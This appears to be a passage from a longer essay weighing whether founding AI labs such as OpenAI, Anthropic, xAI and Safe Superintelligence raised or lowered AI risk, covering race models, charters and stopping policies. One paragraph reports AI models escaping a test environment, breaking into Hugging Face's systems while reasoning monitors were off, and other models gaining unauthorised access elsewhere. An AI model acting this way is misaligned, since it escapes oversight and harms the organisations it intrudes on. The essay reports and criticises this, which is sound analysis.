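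In September 2026 the NIH still listed its flagged projects as paused until its detailed rules were ready. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An accident with tuberculosis is much less likely to start a pandemic than one with a transmissible bird flu, so researchers need to show far less benefit to justify tuberculosis work.

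## OpenAI and the companies founded in answer to it

OpenAI's founders started the laboratory in 2015 partly to keep Google from building powerful AI first. They therefore had to mention a rival when defending their work, which Fouchier didn't need to do when defending his bird flu experiments. People who left OpenAI have since founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, each time partly because they distrusted existing developers.

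### "Someone other than Google"

Before OpenAI existed, Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman published a warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence. Altman also said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the remark without naming him and doubt that anyone who talks like this is picturing real deaths.

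They may be right about the joke, but Altman also raised the subject in private. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like start-up employees. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

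The email counts against the theory that Altman invented the danger for an audience, but it is an incomplete argument for building AI. Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI altogether. A founder also needs to know how soon others would build it and whether they would agree to go slowly, because a founder who is right that AI is inevitable could still bring it about years earlier.

Altman did think about restraint. In June 2015 he and Musk were discussing a public letter on regulation, and Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way. He would then release the letter with a message that began "now that we are doing this", when he expected more people to support it. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* records Musk's reply, "Agree on all". Altman may have been right that the head of a laboratory would get a better hearing. But he planned to start the laboratory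 before releasing the letter, whereas Szilard had tried to hold back nuclear research before he asked Roosevelt to fund it.

Musk distrusted Google partly because he had fallen out with its co-founder Larry Page, who looked forward to digital minds competing with people and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Google had also bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. But people at DeepMind were worried about AI too. Shane Legg, one of its founders, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed more about who could be trusted with AI than about whether it was dangerous.

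When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they said they wanted to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return. They didn't mention Google. In an earlier email to Musk, listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman had described the mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. The two statements are compatible, but only the private email made it clear that OpenAI was entering a race.

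Within two years the founders also distrusted one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that he shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but objected that Musk's terms for restructuring OpenAI could make Musk a dictator. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and admitted that even then its chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. "It just isn't zero," he wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). He left OpenAI's board in 2018. By his own estimate, he had helped create a competitor that would probably fail to counterbalance Google, though it could still make Google hurry.

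### Hedley's coalition

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the passage.

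Hedley told the magazine that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, didn't understand how a coalition would help the company beat its competitors. He remembered Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Before OpenAI launched, Brockman had hoped it would be a neutral group that got people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning.

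This account relies only on Hedley's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, and he has since campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Brockman could also reasonably have asked why Google would join a coalition led by a much smaller laboratory. Still, the account is directly relevant to whether OpenAI's founding argument justified what it did. The argument depended on the assumption that others would build AI anyway, and Hedley was proposing a way to find out whether they would agree to build it slowly. If his account is accurate, Brockman treated the proposal as a distraction from the race.

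An agreement would probably have been easier in 2017 than at any time since. Few laboratories had the money and staff to attempt general AI, and none had a product worth billions to give up. Every company founded since has added another party that would have to agree. The biologists who renounced mirror life had similar advantages, but they could also say exactly what they were renouncing, whereas nobody in 2017 knew which AI experiments would turn out to be dangerous. A coalition could have started by agreeing on how to recognise danger, much as Berg's group asked for time to assess the hazards.

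### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter sets out how OpenAI would try to make AGI benefit everyone. It also explains that OpenAI thought it had to build the technology itself, and be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient". The company also feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

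OpenAI therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause commits OpenAI to helping a competitor win, which few companies have promised, and it fits OpenAI's stated aim very well. An organisation that builds AGI only to make sure it goes well has no reason to mind who finishes first, provided the winner is careful. But the clause is a weak stopping condition. OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, so it can avoid the commitment by deciding that none does. The clause also applies only to a project that is ahead. If a careful rival had a 60% chance of succeeding within two years and OpenAI had a 70% chance, OpenAI could keep competing,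 although two developers are most likely to neglect safety when the race is close.

A 2023 post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, suggested a broader test. A company that builds AGI only because of its circumstances should say which ones matter, such as a less careful rival or a Chinese programme, and what it would have to observe to stop. The Charter partly meets this test by naming one event that would make OpenAI stop competing, but it doesn't state what OpenAI would do if Google slowed down.

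The clause still stands, though its legal force is doubtful. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general allowed the change on condition that the new company use the Charter's principles, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. But Hedley and his co-signers point out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the promise isn't in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where they think it would have to be to bind the company legally.

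OpenAI's leaders have since given less prominence to the Charter's clause about ceasing to compete. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left it out of a new list of five principles. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That would cover more situations than the clause, including a close race, but it commits OpenAI to much less, because Altman didn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or promise to stop competing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped "safely" from its mission statement. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe its preparations for carrying it out.

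### Leaving to found a competitor

According to Alexander, the disagreement over Hedley's plan and several like it turned Amodei against Brockman. Amodei led a faction that put safety first, but he usually lost to Brockman, whose faction put the business first. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

Alexander, who writes sympathetically about AI safety, uses Amodei's history to rebut the claim that AI companies made up the danger to raise their share prices. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast he said he feared an arms race and hoped laboratories would cooperate. These statements are much better evidence of his sincerity than the age of the argument that AI is dangerous, because he made them when he had no company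 to promote, though they don't show that he was right to start one.

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and had similar fears, also left, in 2021, but he founded a nonprofit to study how to make AI do what people intend. He later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Distrusting OpenAI was a reason to leave it, but to justify founding a competitor, Amodei also needed to believe that a careful company at the frontier would achieve more than a nonprofit outside it.

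Sutskever took longer to leave. In November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. The board had legal power over the company but couldn't have stopped the staff from continuing the work elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

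Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. They promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A company with no product on the market doesn't force rivals to rush out a chatbot, so it should speed up the race less than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But it still needs researchers, computing power and investors.

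OpenAI treated Safe Superintelligence as a competitor for money almost immediately. While raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked investors not to back Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic or xAI, according to The Information. This didn't break OpenAI's Charter, which promises help to a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, because none of the three was known to be that close. Still, OpenAI was trying to keep money from two companies founded by its own former safety advocates.

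### Musk returns as a participant

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced the company in July. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November.

A person can call for everyone to stop building a technology and then build it if they refuse, just as Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb and then worked on it. Musk's case is weaker than Bethe's because he set up the company before he had seen how anyone would answer the letter. A six-month pause would also have done him no harm, since he had no model near GPT-4 and would have gained time to catch up. This is some evidence that he was insincere, or that he was asking others to accept a limit that wouldn't affect him, but he had been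 warning about AI for nearly a decade and may well have wanted the pause anyway.

Fortune (2023) reports that Musk had hoped OpenAI would balance Google and complained about what it became. He could therefore have defended xAI as a balance to OpenAI, just as OpenAI was meant to balance Google. By June 2025 he was giving a different reason. He said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and would "rather be a participant".

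That is only the replaceability argument. Altman at least claimed in 2015 that it mattered who built AI first, whereas Musk gives no reason to think that AI will be safer because he takes part. If he is right that it will happen regardless, his participation does little harm, but his only remaining reason for it is that he prefers to be involved. The students in the experiments who took €10 because the mice would die anyway could have said much the same. Musk's conduct is coherent and his remark is candid, but the remark doesn't justify the company.

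### How careful founders can raise the risk

Each of these founders could truthfully say that others were already building AI. But even a founder who was more careful than the existing developers could have increased the danger if they overlooked their own effect on the race to build it.

Suppose a developer working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two founders then join, one after the other, each of whom would have only a 10% chance working alone. All are equally likely to finish first, and only the first to finish matters. Competition makes everyone hurry, which multiplies each developer's risk by 1.5 when there are two developers and by 2 when there are three.

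| Developers | Overall risk the newest founder expects, ignoring their own effect on the race | Overall risk after everyone hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | | 20% |
| One careful founder joins | 15% | 22.5% |
| A second careful founder joins | 20% | 26.7% |

Both founders expect to lower the risk but end up raising it. The second seems to have a better excuse than the first, because the field is more dangerous by the time he joins, partly as a result of the first founder's work. The figures are invented, and a weaker effect from competition would reverse the result. If competition multiplied the risk by only 1.1 and then 1.2, the overall risk would fall to 16.5% and then 16%, and both founders would have been right to join.

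Competition also reduces one danger the founders worried about and increases another. An extra company makes it harder for one person to control the most powerful AI, the danger Musk and Sutskever meant when they wrote about a dictatorship. But it also leaves everyone less time for precautions, which OpenAI worried about in its Charter. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), but still maintained that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They are probably right, so someone who mainly fears a dictatorship has a fairly good reason to found another company, and a much better one than someone who mainly fears losing control of the AI itself.

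### Would Google have got there anyway?

Defenders of the founders can answer that the large technology firms would have reached the same point without them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, but didn't release it as a public chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Google couldn't have developed the underlying technology in that time, so it must have had most of it already.

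The same dates also support the founders' critics. Google had a capable chatbot but held it back until OpenAI's success put pressure on it to release one. OpenAI may therefore have added little to what was technically possible but led companies to release it much sooner. It probably also sped up the research. OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the largest model of its kind, in May 2020, and DeepMind published a larger one in December 2021. Without GPT-3's example, DeepMind might have taken longer to commit to building very large models.

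Altman didn't think OpenAI was ahead. In an October 2020 email listed by Internal Tech Emails, he wrote that it couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. He had a reason to exaggerate because he was trying to raise that money, but his view is consistent with the idea that Google would have got there first. On this evidence, the big firms would very likely have built comparable systems without OpenAI, though perhaps a year or more later. That delay would matter if people had used it to make AI safer, but much less if they had ignored the problem until chatbots made it obvious.

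Investment is a better guide to the effect of the later companies. If investors had a fixed sum for AI, Anthropic and xAI would mostly have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, just as George would take a post that would otherwise go to the keen chemist. But The Information found that investors were increasingly backing several rivals to hedge their bets, which suggests that new companies attracted extra money. Researchers are scarcer than money, and the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence recruited some of theirs from OpenAI, so each company slowed OpenAI a little. OpenAI also lost people who had argued for caution.

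Shared safety work is the best evidence in the founders' favour. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers throughout the industry now use descendants of that method. It made models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse. It also helped to turn GPT-3 into a product millions of people wanted, so the safety researchers helped to start the commercial race some of them feared. OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing when their researchers did this work together, which suggests that rivalry needn't prevent cooperation on safety, though the rivalry was far less intense then.

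Some cooperation has survived. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in 2026 for government reviews of advanced models that would also cover Meta and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. These rules would bind OpenAI and Anthropic too, but the two companies would probably find them easier to meet than their competitors would. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Musk had proposed that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models before release.

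Developers also have to use the methods they share. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its models internally, but the monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running during those tests. According to Not For Private Gain, the models had crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody has shown that competition caused the haste, and OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for delays to models. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so a founder's fear of AI has not been enough to prevent this kind of failure.

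## Anthropic's claim that a careful developer lowers the risk

When Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, they added another competitor to the AI race. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they expected a company run on their plan to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. This is the right comparison, and it lets other people check his argument.

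Anthropic's argument depends on several claims: that others would probably build powerful AI anyway, that a developer's choices make a real difference to the danger, that safety researchers need the most advanced models, that good practice spreads from Anthropic to its competitors, and that a leading AI company can influence the law.

The claim that others would build powerful AI has held up best. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and that larger models were predictably better. The company said it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected. Several American and Chinese companies have since built powerful models. But Anthropic's founders helped bring this about. Some of them had worked out the rules relating a model's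 size to its performance, and their team at OpenAI led the training of GPT-3, which showed competitors what a very large model could do.

Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first depends on a rival, so he would still have two reasons to continue if every other developer stopped.

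He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers decide how to train a model, how closely to examine it and whether to hold it back. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's decisions have made its models much safer than other companies' models.

The best outside evidence isn't very encouraging. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July 2026, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.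 They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The review doesn't compare Anthropic with its rivals, who may be worse, but it suggests that the company's precautions haven't yet been tested on models capable of causing a catastrophe.

### How much a careful entrant has to achieve

Suppose the first developer to finish decides the outcome for everyone, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a new entrant. A careful company then enters, with a 25% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of catastrophe from its system if it does. The overall risk is now 2.5 percentage points from the new company plus three quarters of whatever risk its rivals' systems carry after it enters.

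| Rivals' risk after the company enters | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 25%, because they hurry | 21.3% |
| 23.3% | 20% |
| 20%, unchanged | 17.5% |
| 18%, because they copy good practice | 16% |

Entry lowers the overall risk only if the rivals' risk stays below 23.3%. In the last row, the overall risk falls by four percentage points. About 2.5 points come from the entrant's care, since a careful developer sometimes wins in place of a careless one, and 1.5 come from better practice at other companies.

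The company has little room for error, because its entry does harm if it raises the rivals' risk by more than a sixth. The company may also overrate its own care. If its system would actually carry an 18% risk, the rivals' risk has to stay below 20.7% for entry to help, so almost any hurrying by the rivals would cancel the benefit. A company with a better chance of finishing first has more room. With a 50% chance and a 10% risk, it would still lower the total risk as long as the rivals' risk stayed below 30%. This gives a careful company a reason to try to lead, although trying to lead may be what makes the others hurry.

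The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only one system matters. If the entrant's system had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and the rivals' systems independently had a 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 28%. The entrant would then have to cut its rivals' risk from 20% to about 11% to bring the total back to 20%.

Amodei's examples of misuse, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, fit this second version better, because criminals can use the least careful company's model no matter who built the first one. His best reply is that carefully built AI can help defend people against carelessly built AI. If so, the entrant might lower the danger from its rivals' systems without changing how those rivals behave, but it would have to lower that danger a great deal.

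### What models of races predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modeled mathematically how competition might affect safety. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

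The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much teams differ in what they want. When *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, so the gain is proportional to *s* × *e* / μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* equals μ / (*e* × *n*), with a maximum of 1.

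With μ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. If enmity is half as great, two teams take full precautions, and adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams also increase the danger when all the teams know one another's capabilities.

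They found that more teams can mean less risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and enmity at one half, their formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Anthropic can fairly object that it claims to be a different kind of competitor, while every team in this model has the same attitude to its rivals. A team with no enmity would take full precautions, because it would lose nothing if another team succeeded. OpenAI promised something similar when it said it would assist a careful project that was about to win. But Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not win, which implies high enmity towards at least some rivals, and in the model such a team accepts more danger in order to win.

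Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this reason for racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too, so even a country that cares only about its own interests may lose by racing. People who favour a race between countries usually think that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

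Some models of AI development leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to people other than the developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster than those who take precautions, but any disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. A real company would keep most of the profits while a disaster would harm everyone else too, so it has more reason to neglect safety than a developer in that model.

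*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that built up a risk to themselves. They chose unsafe development when they fell behind, which suggests that a careful company could make its competitors less safe by getting ahead of them. But the players risked only their own winnings, and they couldn't copy safety techniques from the leader, which is how Anthropic expects its lead to make competitors safer.

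### Does safety research need the most advanced models?

Anthropic says that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. In 2023, it gave four reasons why smaller models weren't enough. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate a question before a human judge, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how well a method works as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need strong evidence of this, which can probably come only from large models.

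These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but not necessarily to found a company that builds and sells them. Outsiders can do some of the work if developers give them access. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and Amodei now wants every company to host evaluators with the access an employee would have. In 2021 few companies would have agreed to that. Outsiders also can't decide to train a model differently or ensure that a company uses their findings. The better argument for Anthropic having its own models is the one it gave in 2023, that it wanted an organisation able to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

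Anthropic can do this research near the frontier without leading it, and that seems to have been its aim at first. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably cost the company a lot, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. It is some of the best evidence from any AI company that its leaders meant what they said about not wanting to speed up the race.

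Anthropic later released models that led the field. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the complaint that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models, then changed course without clearly saying so. It is hard to establish what people understood from private conversations. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. But it also wrote that it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and its later releases are hard to square with that.

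### Does good practice spread?

Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because of what he calls the "race to the top," in which competition pushes developers to match each other's safety practices. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Skilled people prefer to work for responsible companies, so competitors have to match Anthropic's practices to hire them. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure, and detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee the industry.

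When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, because companies compete fiercely for scarce researchers. But Amodei doesn't name any of the practices or companies, and a company can become more interested in a practice without adopting it.

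Published safety policies are easier to check. In September 2023 Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger precautions as models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This looks like a race to the top, although others deserve some of the credit. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies to set out their safety policies before an international summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably made such policies more common and more detailed. But the worked example requires rivals' systems to become less dangerous, and a written policy doesn't guarantee that.

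The evidence that the company influences governments is similar. Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators, and a White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. A careful nonprofit could have made the same proposal, but it couldn't have shown that a leading AI company could comply with it. But a reader of a post by an Anthropic recruit complained that many of the company's employees seem to want much stronger limits on AI than the company lobbies for.

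Publishing analyses of risk can also conflict with slowing the race. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about the race effect, but it is also convenient for one with trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the assessment published. He suggested that Congress demand the full version.

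### Being ahead speeds up the field

Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the plan. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead and that its record supports the strategy.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on which benchmarks the evaluators use and how they use them. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help with the research.

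Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if better methods alone have doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Progress also comes from more computing power, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to allow for good ideas becoming harder to find. The estimate is rough, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain.

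None of this measures Anthropic's effect on its rivals. The estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That may be because Anthropic is accelerating more than the rest of the industry, or because METR could see Anthropic's unreleased models, which make the acceleration obvious, but not other companies'. Rivals may be speeding up just as much in private.

There is still good reason to think that Anthropic hurries its competitors. Investors and customers compare the leading models, and a company that falls behind loses both. If one developer gets twice as much done in a year, its competitors also have less time to study each new generation of models before they have to release a competing one. Anthropic's safety researchers can also use AI to work faster, which could make up for some of the lost time, but only if faster research solves safety problems as readily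 as it raises benchmark scores.

### The promise to stop

A company that fears both the technology and its own effect on the AI race needs to know when it would stop. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's precautions, until the precautions caught up. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

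In October 2024 the company added a much broader exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. This made the replaceability argument part of the company's own stopping condition. OpenAI published a similar exception in April 2025, which suggests that a race to the top can spread loopholes as well as precautions.

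Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own. It separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advanced.

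The change fits Anthropic's founding argument, but it makes the stopping condition least likely to apply in a close race, when it would be most needed. It also resembles weakness of will in Holton's sense, since the company gave up a resolution under pressure. In its defence, Anthropic says it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt binding limits, but learned that governments moved slowly. Yet in March 2023, before it made the promise, the company had already warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races, the same pressure it cited in 2026.

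The policy still contains warning thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic revised two of them, the ones for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons (*Risk Report*, 2026). Reaching the research threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Cotra, AI progress reaches it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

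Outsiders had trouble finding out whether it had reached the threshold. In the report it published in August, Anthropic put the gain in research speed below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less confident in the version it kept private. There it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

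METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met it. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

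METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic didn't adequately support its position in the corresponding part of its February report, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. A company deciding whether it has passed its own warning line has an interest in finding that it hasn't, and here Anthropic told the public less than it told its evaluators, though the August wording could be an honest judgement about a borderline number. Letting METR see the private figures was the best thing Anthropic did, because otherwise nobody outside the company would have known about the difference.

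Amodei offers a simpler stopping condition. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping might also be right if safe AI is possible but not soon enough, if someone else could build it but Anthropic could not, or if Anthropic increases the danger from its rivals more than it reduces the danger from its own systems.

The condition also reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted in 2023. That year it described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, and said it should assume it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Now it will continue unless something persuades it that safe AI is impossible. Hans Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb programme hoping to prove that no design could work, but found that calculations could rule out only one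 design at a time. AI researchers have the same difficulty, because the failure of every known safety method would not prove that safe AI is impossible.

Stopping has meanwhile become far more expensive. Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company could probably renegotiate or resell some of this capacity, but its managers would have to weigh a halt knowing that the company could pay the rest only if it kept growing.

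### Would anyone believe a company that stopped?

Speaking only for himself, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would pause in response to a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell whether the model was malign, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or people might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers, those hypesters" and carry on.

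Karnofsky's answer is sensible about consequences, but it makes the case for pausing depend uncomfortably on Anthropic's reputation. The company says that in the pessimistic scenario its job would be to sound the alarm, but by then it would have spent years selling the technology it was warning about. Another participant in the discussion noted how often people say that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The more people believe this, the less a pause would achieve, and the weaker Karnofsky's reason for pausing would be.

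People may heed Anthropic's warnings more than its critics expect, even though it builds the technology it warns about. In the surveys by Attari and colleagues, a climate researcher with a large carbon footprint lost most of his credibility, but support for his policies fell only slightly. Halting development would itself be a credible warning, because Anthropic would lose so much that nobody could easily explain the decision as marketing.

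### Could safety work make the failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety work itself may do harm, which is a more basic objection than one to Anthropic's judgement. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they do. On these assumptions, safety measures make the eventual damage worse, just as equipment that helps a climber get higher makes the fall worse if he is bound to fall.

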